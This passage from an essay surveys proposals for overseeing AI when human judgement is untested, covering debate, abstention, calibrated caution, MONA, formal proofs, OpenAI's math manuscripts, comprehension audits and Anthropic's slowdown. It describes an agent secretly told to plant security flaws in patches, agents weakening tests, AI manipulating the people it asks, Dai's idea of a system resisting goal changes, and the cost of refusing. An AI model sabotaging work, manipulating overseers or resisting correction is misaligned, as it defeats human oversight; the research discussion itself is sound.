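Part B may not be too difficult to learn, because people can rate arguments and a model can learn to predict their ratings. Developers could then search for the arguments with the highest predicted ratings. Dai thinks this has some chance of working, but he sees no reason to be confident that leaving out A and C would be safe, especially over the long run. This search could also have the same problem as best-of-*n* selection, because it favours bad arguments that people would find convincing.

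Part A is hard to learn because there is too little data. For example, Gettier's counterexamples to the old definition of knowledge are easy to appreciate once stated, but philosophers produce ideas like that very rarely, so a model has few examples from which to learn how people come up with them. Part C is hard because nobody can observe the hidden state. A philosopher's published papers show what she concluded, but not how reading Gettier changed what she would find convincing ten years later.

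Dai wrote this by early 2019, when language models were much weaker. Today's models can produce philosophical arguments in any quantity, so the shortage of data may matter less than he expected. But nobody knows whether those arguments include the ideas that people would eventually have found important, or whether the positions a model states would change over a long argument as a thoughtful person's views would.

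One commenter on Dai's post was more hopeful, suggesting that researchers could build better and better models of philosophical reasoning and compare them with one another and with human reasoning the models hadn't seen. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could become more confident in them. The models wouldn't have to give identical answers, as long as each rated the others' answers as acceptable and not disastrous.

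Dai replied that all the models might fail on a class of philosophical problems that nobody had yet thought to test. The models' agreement would also be weaker evidence if they had learned from much the same text, just as ten papers based on one theory can be little stronger evidence than one.

### How much has to carry over?

Carlsmith and Dai disagree largely about how good AI systems need to be at philosophy, and how soon. Carlsmith thinks developers need systems that follow instructions, don't escape human control, and help people deal with later problems, not a system they could trust to rule the world. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he writes that strange, inhuman drives in AI systems worry him less than they worry Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, especially in systems of intermediate capability. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone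 Dies* that such drives would lead to catastrophe in a much more powerful system.

Carlsmith thinks a concept only has to withstand the pressure that a particular system actually puts on it, not every possible attempt to stretch it. He expects a system that tries to be honest to meet fewer bizarre cases than one that tries to be as honest as possible. Most of the worst things a system could do are also easy to classify. People don't need sophisticated philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill them, copy itself onto other computers without permission or lie about its motives.

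Many philosophical mistakes are not disastrous. People have probably always made them, in politics and in everyday life, and have often had the chance to correct them later. Strange cases can also matter less because they are strange. Someone who values life may not care much whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program counts as alive. This is less reassuring in the case of a copied mind, since a copy that thinks it is a person might have a great deal to lose.

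Carlsmith would therefore build reliable systems for ordinary research first, then use them to work out how to handle the questions that require more human-like judgement. He accepts that the risk of manipulation may need to be addressed before then, because the systems that help with the research will already be able to influence the people they work with.

In a reply to the essay, Dai argued that this approach understates the difficulty. Feedback from human philosophers is slow and expensive, and he doesn't think it is safe to have a superhuman system optimise for their ratings. A model might seem philosophically competent without having learned everything that matters. Since philosophers disagree so widely, many of them must be wrong. Developers would apparently have to impose one tradition on everyone or find a way to reproduce all of them, mistakes included, and Dai finds neither acceptable.

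He is most concerned about a period in which AI systems are better than people at nearly everything except philosophy. He thinks it might be too late for people to stop by then. He later described one narrow way out, which is for the systems to realise that they are bad at philosophy and understand why that is a reason to pause. He expects them to lack this understanding too by default, although it may be somewhat easier to teach than philosophy.

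## Can AI be confined to questions people can judge?

In his May 2025 exchange with Dai, Irving was more hopeful than Dai that people would make progress on hard philosophy. He also thought they might manage without that progress. If an oversight procedure could identify the questions it couldn't settle, people could refuse those and still get a lot of help with the rest. He supported this with an argument from the history of physics.

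### Knowing the limits of a theory

Newton's mechanics is, strictly speaking, wrong, but engineers still use it to build bridges. Call it theory A, and call relativity, which replaced it for very fast objects, theory B. Irving considered a hard case in which AI systems have discovered B but no oversight method gives people access to it. People still know the range of speeds, sizes and energies over which they have tested A. A debater can therefore argue that a question has no trustworthy answer because any answer would require applying A outside that range. A judge can assess this argument without understanding B.

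For example, Newton's formula for the energy of a moving object gives a figure about 0.75% too low at a tenth of the speed of light, and more than two-thirds too low at nine-tenths. A physicist in 1850 could not have calculated either error. But she would have known that nobody had tested the formula at such speeds, which was reason enough not to rely on it there.

This approach caps capability, because the AI systems know B but people can't use it. Irving thought people had a good chance of getting by under such a cap, unless only B is good enough, for instance because AI systems are competing and B gives one of them a decisive advantage.

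He also pointed out that the limits of Newton's theory began to appear long before anyone had a replacement. That is true, but people didn't always recognise them as limits. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. He had already explained oddities in the orbit of Uranus by predicting an unseen planet, Neptune, so he proposed another one near the Sun. Astronomers looked for it for decades before Einstein showed that the fault lay in the theory.

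Dai's main objection was that nobody can state the range in which a philosophical theory is right. People can see that it fails on certain questions, but they have no quantity like speed or energy with which to locate where the failures begin. Even a scale that seems obvious can mislead. Suppose people now work for 45 years and draw a pension for 20, and that people who live to three hundred would work for 190 years and draw one for 85. Those numbers of years are far outside anyone's experience, but the ratio of retired years to working years is almost the same as today's. A judge would have to know which measure matters for fairness before she could say whether the new pension law was out of range. For the copied mind, it is hard to think of any scale.

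He also worried about adversaries. He asked Irving to imagine an AI system built on debate that used Newton's theory in place of human judgement to answer physics questions. A rival who knew relativity could look for questions the system got wrong. Refusing those questions would help only if the system could identify them, and a rival would have an incentive to find ones it had missed.

### Noticing unfamiliar cases

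Plaut wants AI systems to recognise unfamiliar situations and then ask for help or fall back on something safe. He doesn't think training can remove the need for this. A robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter can't work out from its training whether it may break a vase in its way. A human supervisor could tell it, but constant supervision would take too many people, so he wants agents to request supervision when they need it.

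The agent first has to detect that something has changed. Plaut and his collaborators studied this in CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran straight past it to the right wall. They then let the agent get help by handing control to a more capable player.

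Two simple rules worked best. Under one, the agent asked for help when it gave even its preferred move a low probability. Under the other, it asked at random moments, so an agent that had wandered for a long time had probably asked. This second rule worked only because running to the wall does no harm in this game. Several more sophisticated detectors did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is too subtle a change for them to detect.

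Language models gave better results. The researchers told 12 models that they could quit a task, and listed situations in which they had to quit, such as when they couldn't rule out harmful consequences. Over 144 simulated tasks, the average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while the helpfulness score fell by only 0.03. An AI model assigned the scores, and some of the gain may have come from the reminder to be safe rather than from quitting.

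Plaut and his collaborators also proved that an agent can do nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even when some mistakes are irreparable. The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are.

If no mentor is available, the agent can abstain. Suppose acting is worth 1 in a completely familiar situation, abstaining is worth 0, and the value of acting falls by at most 2 for each unit of distance from the familiar. At distance *d*, acting is then worth at least 1 − 2*d*, so within half a unit it can't be worse than abstaining. Plaut's algorithm explores nearby cases and abstains in distant ones, including some where acting would have been fine. But the answers to moral questions may not change this gradually. In the copying story, the answer might reverse because of one small detail, whether the process killed the original man.

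All these methods check whether a situation is unfamiliar to the AI system, which may not be the same as being unfamiliar to people. A model trained on everything philosophers have written about personal identity might treat the copied mind as a familiar case and never refer it to a person. If the model did refer the case, it would receive the probate judge's untested opinion.

### Adjusting caution to results

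A developer might prefer to say how much harm is acceptable and let the system work out how cautious to be. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe a way to do this:

1. The main AI system proposes several actions and scores each for usefulness. One of them is a safe fallback, such as doing nothing.
2. Weaker overseers also score each action. An action's penalty is the total difference between their scores for it and their scores for the fallback.
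3. The procedure chooses the action with the highest value of usefulness − λ × penalty, where λ is the current level of caution.
4. Someone observes whether the action did harm, and λ changes by η(ℓ − α). Here ℓ is 1 if there was harm and 0 if not, α is the acceptable rate of harm, and η sets the size of the adjustment.

If α is 5% and η is 0.3, each harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel out one harmful one. If harm kept occurring more often than once in 20 decisions, λ would rise until the procedure chose only the fallback, which by assumption does no harm. After *n* decisions, the average rate of harm is therefore at most

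α + [(λ\* − λ₀)/η + 1]/*n*,

where λ₀ is the starting level of caution and λ\* is the level at which the procedure always chooses the fallback. If λ₀ = 0 and λ\* = 3, the second term is 3.7 percentage points after 300 decisions and about 0.1 after 10,000.

The guarantee makes no assumption about which situations arise, so it still holds under distribution shift. That makes it unusually attractive here, since most guarantees about human judgement fail when the distribution shifts.

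Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real programming problems. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each. Half the time, it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker model reviewed each patch, and the minimal patch served as the fallback.

| Rule for choosing a patch | Flawed patches accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
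| Always the minimal one | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough one | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The procedure kept close to its targets but solved few problems. It also doesn't seem to have gained much from the overseers' judgement. A developer who chose at random, taking the most thorough patch one time in eleven and the minimal patch otherwise, would also accept flaws 5% of the time and would solve about 13.5% of the problems. At the 5% target, the overseers' judgement therefore added about two solved problems in 300.

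The method did better in a text adventure game with labels for unethical choices. With a target of 15%, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

Under human distribution shift, the procedure is weakest at its fourth step, which requires somebody to observe the harm. If reviewers notice only half of the harm, the procedure will hold the harm they notice to 5%, while the true rate settles at up to 10%. If they don't recognise a kind of harm, that harm never changes λ. Overman and Bayati also say that controlling a long-run average is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

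### Rewarding what people can foresee

When an AI system learns from the final result of a long task, a good result reinforces every step that led to it, including steps that nobody understood. Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose rewarding each step according to how useful a person expects it to be, whatever happens later. (Lindner's remarks on AXRP were about this method.)

Suppose an agent rewriting the hospital's dosing software can begin in an ordinary way or a strange one. A reviewer expects the ordinary start to be worth 6 and the strange one 2. The finished work would actually score 6 after the ordinary start and 9 after the strange one. Training on the final score teaches the agent to choose the strange start, but MONA teaches it to choose the ordinary one.

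That is the right lesson if the strange start secretly weakens the tests that produce the final score, but if it is good engineering, the hospital loses the benefit. Because the reviewer can't tell which it is, the method limits the agent to plans whose value people can see in advance, a limit that doesn't apply to training on the results of chess games.

MONA does not improve the approval itself, and people can also be out of distribution when they look ahead. An official who approves each clause of the pension law because it seems a sensible step towards fairness is still using an idea of fairness that nobody has tested on people who live to three hundred.

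### Letting a machine check the work

Irving also suggested writing part of a subject in a formal language. People use familiar judgements to check a *specification*, a precise statement of what the work must achieve, and a computer then checks the work against it. Once people trust the specification, they can build on it, so the next stage needs fewer human answers. For the dosing software, a specification might require the new code to give the same dose as the old code for every possible patient. The reviewer could read that requirement in a minute, and a proof would cover all 40,000 lines.

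Checks like this could also help when there is too much work for people to review. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) proposes that people approve a project's main decisions and automatic checks compare every change with those decisions. In the paper's model, some changes are bad because they rest on out-of-date information. Suppose 23% are bad, and reviewers can read 100 changes a week and catch four-fifths of the bad ones they read. About 5 bad changes get through when agents make 100 changes a week, and about 51 when they make 300. An automatic check that caught nine-tenths of the bad changes would let through about 7 of those 300. The numbers are illustrative, and the paper reports no measured benefit. If the record of approved decisions is out of date, the check will pass changes that agree with it.

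A specification can also be wrong from the start. If the old dosing software rounded doses up for very small babies, new code proven to match it would make the same mistake.

Mathematicians face this problem when they use *Lean*, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, a famous unsolved problem. They write the statement in Lean as: beyond any number, there are two different primes *p* and *q* with *p* − *q* ≤ 2. This looks reasonable, but when *p* and *q* are counting numbers, Lean computes 3 − 10 as 0, so any two different primes satisfy the condition if *p* is the smaller one. Lean would correctly accept a short proof of this statement, but the original problem would still be unsolved.

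Dai thought formalisation was basically not a viable approach for philosophy. He knew of no formal philosophical theory that had held up over time, while several had looked good at first and turned out to be flawed. Irving replied that flawed theories can still be useful within their range, as Newton's physics is, though he accepted that formalising the philosophical questions might be hard. Another participant doubted that the most important questions could be formalised. Whether releasing the next AI system would be good or bad, for example, depends on how the whole world would respond, and nobody knows how to turn that into something a computer could prove.

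### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics should be the easiest subject for a machine to check. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from an unreleased model in a 249-page document, each with a formal proof that a computer could recheck, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). OpenAI said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and it took responsibility for their correctness.

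On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems, far more than before. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model. About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

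OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI revised 14 others, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* lists problems with their proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts.

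Independent review has been slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts connected with number theory, his field. He thought seven were relevant and found only one with a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious, in the proofs that Lean hasn't checked. By late November no one had published a review of the whole collection.

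Some of the papers are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved but couldn't make sense of the paper. With a Lean proof, he could be sure the result was true if the formal statement matched the problem, but he still wouldn't know why it was true or what to do with the idea. According to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, the advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted called the release only the beginning of human understanding of the work.

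The most careful outside check so far was of an earlier result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid motion, which OpenAI published in September with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does accurately reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The mismatch therefore probably doesn't invalidate the result, but a reader who took the Lean check as evidence for the written argument would have been mistaken.

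Mathematicians had mostly stated these problems in advance, in a subject with unusually exact definitions. People still had to compare the formal statement with the intended one and the paper with the code. A formal test of whether the pension law was fair would need the same comparisons, without an agreed definition of fairness to start from.

### What refusing costs, and who pays

Holding back an answer that people can't yet judge sometimes does little harm. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles, has a sound mathematical basis. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Physicists already use the theory successfully, so most of them can wait for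 the proof. But Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians outside the committee can't check the claim, and that they say such secrecy makes needless errors more likely.

Waiting would do much more harm if the answer were a treatment for a fatal disease. How well a cautious system can compete depends largely on how many valuable questions fall outside its limits. In Plaut's experiments with quitting, models lost almost nothing by being cautious, probably because most of the tasks were ordinary ones that a model could do safely. In the programming test, the most thorough patches were both the most useful and the most dangerous. With a target of 5%, the method kept less than a seventh of the extra problems that those patches solved. Irving worried that his own protocol, which rejects claims that rest on a few rare judgements, would exclude the questions on which people most need advice.

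A developer's incentives may also differ from everyone else's. Suppose a system would answer a certain kind of unfamiliar question correctly nine times in ten. The developer and its customer gain 10 from a right answer and lose 5 from a wrong one, but a wrong answer also makes other people lose 200. If the system answers, the developer and customer gain 8.5 on average, while other people lose 20. A developer that refuses protects other people but gives up its share of that gain. If a rival answers the question instead, the developer has lost the business and other people are no safer.

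If other people lost only 20 from a wrong answer, they would lose 2 on average, and refusing would do more harm than good. But nobody knows whether AI is right nine times in ten on questions that people can't judge, so a developer who wants it to answer can always assume a favourable rate.

Plaut thinks companies should not deploy agents in high-stakes work unless people can at least partly supervise them, but he accepts that commercial pressure may lead companies to do it anyway. Gholinejad notes that a software team can limit its agents' output to what reviewers can read, but that doing so gives up the extra capability. A company can keep such a limit more easily if its rivals accept it too, or if they all slow down enough for people to catch up.

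Developers can preserve more of a system's usefulness by having it refuse only part of a question. A system asked about the pension law could check the arithmetic, forecast the fund's balance and list the assumptions that matter most, then report that it has no reliable basis for saying whether the law is fair. Parliament would get most of the technical help but would still have to make the hard judgement about fairness itself. The omission might even be useful, since a confident answer could have hidden the need for that judgement.

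But refusing isn't always safe. Overman and Bayati's guarantee requires a fallback that does no harm, and Plaut's algorithm needs a safe way to abstain. Dai's game with the sentient creatures has no obvious safe option, because leaving it running is also a choice. Similarly, if the probate judge asks an AI system for advice and it properly declines, she still has to rule on the will. If she also declines, the estate goes to whoever would have had it without the copy's claim, so the caution harms the copy.

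## Can people be given the time and conditions to judge new questions?

If the probate judge has to rule tomorrow, no method of oversight will give her a tested opinion about copied minds. She might do better with ten years, good colleagues and nobody trying to influence her. Several proposals would give people conditions like these, or have an AI system work out what people would conclude under them. But Dai pointed out in 2018 that an AI system may change a person's values by asking for guidance on a new question.

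### Asking or guessing

Suppose an AI system manages a company's computers and finds that Dai's seemingly sentient creatures have evolved in one of the company's games. The game uses a third of the servers, and the system has to decide whether to shut it down.

The system could ask the owner, but her answer would probably depend on what it showed her. She would probably agree to stop the program if told that it was unused and filling a third of her servers, but refuse if shown a recording of the creatures gathering round a dead companion. A longer briefing wouldn't solve the problem, because the system would still have to choose which arguments to include. The recording might also change how she thinks about other cases. If it convinced her that every program that avoids damage is a person, the system would follow her new view in its next hundred decisions. Dai worried that a system sincerely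 trying to learn what people want could in effect search for inputs on which their values go wrong.

The system could instead act on its best guess. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has argued that deleting the last copy of a simulated person is wrong because it deprives society of an irreplaceable store of knowledge and experience. One commenter on Dai's questions inferred that the owner may stop the game if she saves it first and might resume it one day. A system that accepted this principle would save the game and then shut it down.

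Dai gave a counterexample in which two isolated computers each contain one creature, and one creature can blow up the other's computer for a small reward. The attacker never had access to the other's knowledge, so it loses nothing by destroying the computer, and the principle seems to permit the killing. Dai thought, without being sure, that it also matters whether the creatures' lives are good or bad. If so, storing a happy population and never resuming it could be a serious wrong.

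The question is even harder if the system might be able to recreate the same creatures from a stored number, or if identical ones might already be living in another copy of the game. Dai expected an AI system to face many choices that it could neither make by itself nor safely ask people about. A very cautious system might do nothing or settle for poor options that seem safe, while a less cautious one might corrupt the people it was trying to help.

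### Learning from idealised people

Dai's *hybrid approach* would base the AI system's ultimate goal on whatever idealised people concluded. These people might be software copies of human brains, living with companions in a familiar and supportive virtual world. Nobody outside could manipulate them, and they would meet strange questions only when they felt ready. They would keep thinking until their principles and judgements about particular cases fitted together, a state philosophers call *reflective equilibrium*.

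Running this simulation would take far too much computing power, so Dai suggested giving the system a hint that it can learn from actual people for the time being. In the game, it would treat the owner's answer as evidence of what the idealised people would say. Once it was capable enough, it would stop relying on her and work out the idealised people's conclusions directly. Dai wanted it to make this switch as early as possible. He thought it wouldn't be safe to wait until actual people began to contradict one another, because they might all be corrupted in the same direction.

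For the same reason, he said that the system should resist any attempt by actual people to change its ultimate goal. This has a serious drawback. Suppose the developers find that the system has badly misunderstood what idealised people would think about the creatures, and they try to correct it. The system may treat the correction as interference by corrupted people, and the fact that they disagree with it doesn't show which side is right.

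A system is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Christiano pointed out that designers can choose who those people are, and that people in the real world may not be the best choice. He suggested that a system could instead accept correction from idealised people, or from people in some safe environment.

He also described how a corrigible agent might work in practice. Developers train a general question-answering system, and the agent repeatedly queries it about what to do to be corrigible to its current user. If the agent were instead corrigible to an idealised version of the owner, it would presumably query what she would want done about the creatures if she had thought about them for years in good conditions. But the idealised owner is hypothetical, so any correction from her would be the system's own prediction, and the agent's corrigibility would not help if the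 system predicted badly.

Dai also doubted that idealised people would be perfectly safe, and thought that some tension between corrigibility and safety would therefore remain.

### Are idealised people out of distribution too?

Shah objected that the real world might itself be unfamiliar to someone who had lived in a safe virtual one. As an example, he quoted an account in which the writer Christopher Hitchens considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique, then agreed to undergo it and quickly changed his mind. Shah said that in many situations he would trust the people who were there over idealised people reasoning from a distance.

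Christiano replied that idealised people could choose any experience they thought would improve their views. Dai added that, unlike real people, they could wait until they had found a safe way to have that experience. This partly persuaded Shah, though he noted that someone might decline to be waterboarded even when the experience was important for deciding what to do for others.

Another participant, Vladimir Slepnev, had pointed out that simulated people might also work out that they were in a simulation and behave differently. Dai had noted that they might look after themselves instead of the people they were copied from. Both problems could affect the decision about the game. If the people deliberating were software, they would have a personal interest in ruling that nobody may switch off a conscious program.

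### Protecting real people

A group of real people could deliberate without any simulation. Suppose the developers chose twelve people with no stake in the company and gave them a year. The group would read accounts of the creatures by writers who disagreed and examine the game's records, and no AI system would argue with them. The developers would then train the system on the group's reasons as well as its verdict. Shah similarly hoped that each AI system would learn careful reasoning from its own highly trained supervisors.

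If the group spent a year on each question, the system would have to extend a few careful verdicts to thousands of new cases. The group would also need protection from manipulation, which is hard to provide. Dai pointed out that an AI system can easily learn to manipulate people because it can test whether they have adopted the values it wanted. Learning to protect people from manipulation is much harder, because nobody knows exactly how manipulation differs from useful discussion. Cutting off all outside contact would keep manipulators out, but the group would miss arguments it needed to hear. Anyone who chose what the group could read would have a great deal of influence over its verdict.

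Supervisors with this much power might become corrupt themselves, and Dai doubted training could reliably prevent it. Christiano thought trained supervisors could teach a system how to help people but couldn't replace the people it was helping. He wanted research into how values become corrupted, and AI systems that are better at helping people clarify what they want than at manipulating them. He also thought the default settings of potentially manipulative products could greatly affect how people's values develop.

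### When should people stop thinking?

More reflection might also make people's judgement worse. One commenter on Dai's proposals thought that reflection can lead people to almost any conclusion, and that instinct is the better safeguard. For example, someone might conclude from a grand theory of society that they should kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, even though they feel instinctively that killing so many people is wrong.

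In this example people are right to trust their instinct, since they have long experience of killing and none of the promised golden age. Dai did not trust instinct about anything as unfamiliar as the creatures, and the owner's gut reaction to them might depend on whether they have large eyes. He agreed that reflection often goes wrong, but saw no remedy except learning to reflect better, perhaps with help from AI.

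Developers could give the same question to several separate groups, each with the arguments in a different order. If the groups reached different conclusions, the developers would know that the result depended on something irrelevant. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the conclusion was right, because people can share a mistake, as many philosophers did when they accepted the old definition of knowledge as justified true belief.

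It is also hard to tell when a group has finished judging a question. Suppose its members change their verdict at random, once every five years on average, and the developers accept any verdict that lasts a year. A verdict has an *e*^(−0.2), or about 82%, chance of lasting that long, but the group has a 1 − *e*^(−4), or about 98%, chance of changing its mind at least once in the next 20 years. The developers would usually accept a verdict that the group would later abandon, and a longer trial would delay action. A change of mind does less harm if people can still undo what they did. In his summary of Dai's ideas, Shah wrote that AI systems should help people work out what they care about before anyone makes drastic and irreversible changes, especially changes that would prevent people from working it out.

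### Checking that people understand what they approve

An AI company can check whether the people approving a change to a training program understand it, even though it can't wait ten years before approving the change. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed *comprehension audits*, which resemble the oral examination for a doctorate. Auditors from outside the company choose a piece of research and spend up to about ninety minutes questioning the people responsible for it.

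The research might be an experiment, a new dataset or a change in how the company trains its models. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result is responsible for all of it, even if AI agents did nearly everything. The auditors first study the code and records without telling the responsible staff, then call them to a meeting with too little notice to cram. During the meeting, the staff may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to analyse it or answer questions.

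The team must thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves, and the process that produced it. It must also be quite familiar with the findings and the analysis. Someone on the team has to be able to answer questions about each important point, and the team should already have this understanding when it approves the work. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what the field generally knows.

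Suppose AI agents wrote a filter that removes bad material from a company's training data, and three employees approved it. They can describe the design and the tests, but none of them can explain why the filter throws away a tenth of the medical text. A gap this serious would count as a *failure*. The company would have to stop developing the filter, and could not release or internally use any model that depends on it, until the auditors confirmed that someone understood the problem. For smaller gaps, the company would get a *conditional pass* with a deadline for fixing them. If the meeting didn't take place in time, the restrictions for a failure would apply until it did. After repeated failures, the unit responsible would lose its permission to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases.

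The company could appeal, but the restrictions would normally stay in place during the appeal. The employees would face no punishment, because fear for their jobs would give them more reason to bluff.

The evidence for the proposal is indirect. Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source projects at 224 organisations with prominent AI work. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by 54% for pull requests without detectable AI use. For those with AI use, the rate was 64% below the overall rate in early 2024. This suggests reviewers were paying less attention to each line. However, the typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may not have written fewer comments in total. Throughout the period, about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use had a human reviewer. None of these figures measures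 understanding, and reviewers at the leading companies may behave differently.

Nobody has tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company. The proposed pilot would run for three months, with at least 22 audits and no binding penalties. It would take roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. It would test whether two auditors grading separately agree at least 90% of the time. If the auditors found hardly any gaps in understanding, nobody would know whether the staff understood their work or the auditors had missed the gaps. The auditors might also hesitate to fail a company they relied on for access or income.

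Even a perfect audit would test only part of human judgement. Under the rubric, errors of scientific judgement do not count as failures of comprehension, so a team can pass by explaining clearly how it reached a mistaken conclusion. The engineers who run the game might explain every detail of how the creatures evolved and still not know whether shutting it down would count as killing them.

### What a slower pace would buy

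In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to slow down, though not to halt development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps: giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and attempting global coordination. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, if developers used the time to advance alignment.

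The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what the co-founder wanted to use the time to improve: operations, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside models) and testing. He also wanted more time for public deliberation, which is closer to what Dai's problem requires. For human judgement to catch up, people would have to spend some of the extra time deliberating. Reviewers would need to study systems before new ones replaced them, and courts and legislatures would need to work through real disputes.

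A single delay might not give people enough time. Suppose AI raises ten serious new questions a year and society can settle four, so the backlog grows by six a year. If no new questions arrived for a year, society would settle four old ones, but the backlog would then grow by six a year again. Even if new questions arrived at half the rate, it would grow by one a year. To keep up, society would need to face at most four new questions a year or find a faster way to settle them.

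Dai also feared that some approaches to alignment would mainly speed up work whose results are easy to check. He compared this to the *polynomial hierarchy*, which ranks computational problems by difficulty. A computer can quickly check solutions to the problems at the bottom. Harder problems are more like asking whether a chess move works against every possible reply, and whether the next move does too. If philosophy is more like the harder problems, or doesn't fit in the hierarchy at all, it could fall even further behind technology.

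Anthropic has since taken some small steps. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, it delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, and it wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A comparison with comprehension audits gives some idea of what people could do in that time. Two trained auditors working at the pilot's rate would complete two audits a week. If they picked work at random and recognised every failure, their chances of finding at least one would be:

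| Wait | Audits completed | If 5% of work would fail | If 10% would fail | If 25% would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4 | 19% | 34% | 68% |
| 60 days | 17 | 58% | 83% | 99% |
| 90 days | 25 | 72% | 93% | over 99% |

So auditors could discover widespread ignorance among the staff in 60 days, but 14 days would often be too short. The company would still need time to fix whatever the auditors found. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the companies' current commitments to outside evaluators don't include testing what staff understand. Tech Trenches also objects that Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough, and that outsiders can't verify the delay.

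Other critics think the planned slowdown is far too short. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, because the United States isn't that far ahead of China. He was writing about aligning superintelligent systems, and people might need even longer to settle questions like the status of the creatures. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads Amodei as relying on good operations and moderate caution to make the risks acceptable. Better operations would help a company follow its rules about the game, but not decide what those rules should be.

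Slowing down also has serious drawbacks. Amodei says that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and AI might produce cures like that sooner without a slowdown. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Rivalry makes even a modest slowdown difficult. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected the idea because "whoever wins AI wins", while Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) says that companies face similar pressure because a rival can win over customers, investors and researchers every week that a company holds back.

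A general slowdown might also delay the AI systems that Christiano hoped would help people clarify what they want. Developers could try to exempt these systems, but a system that understands people well enough to help them think may also be good at manipulating them.

A slowdown in frontier AI development also wouldn't stop the world from changing. Rodriguez points out that people could keep using today's models, which she thinks could still transform science, medicine and the economy. Parliament might therefore have to write the pension law for people who live to three hundred even if no company ever trained a more capable model.
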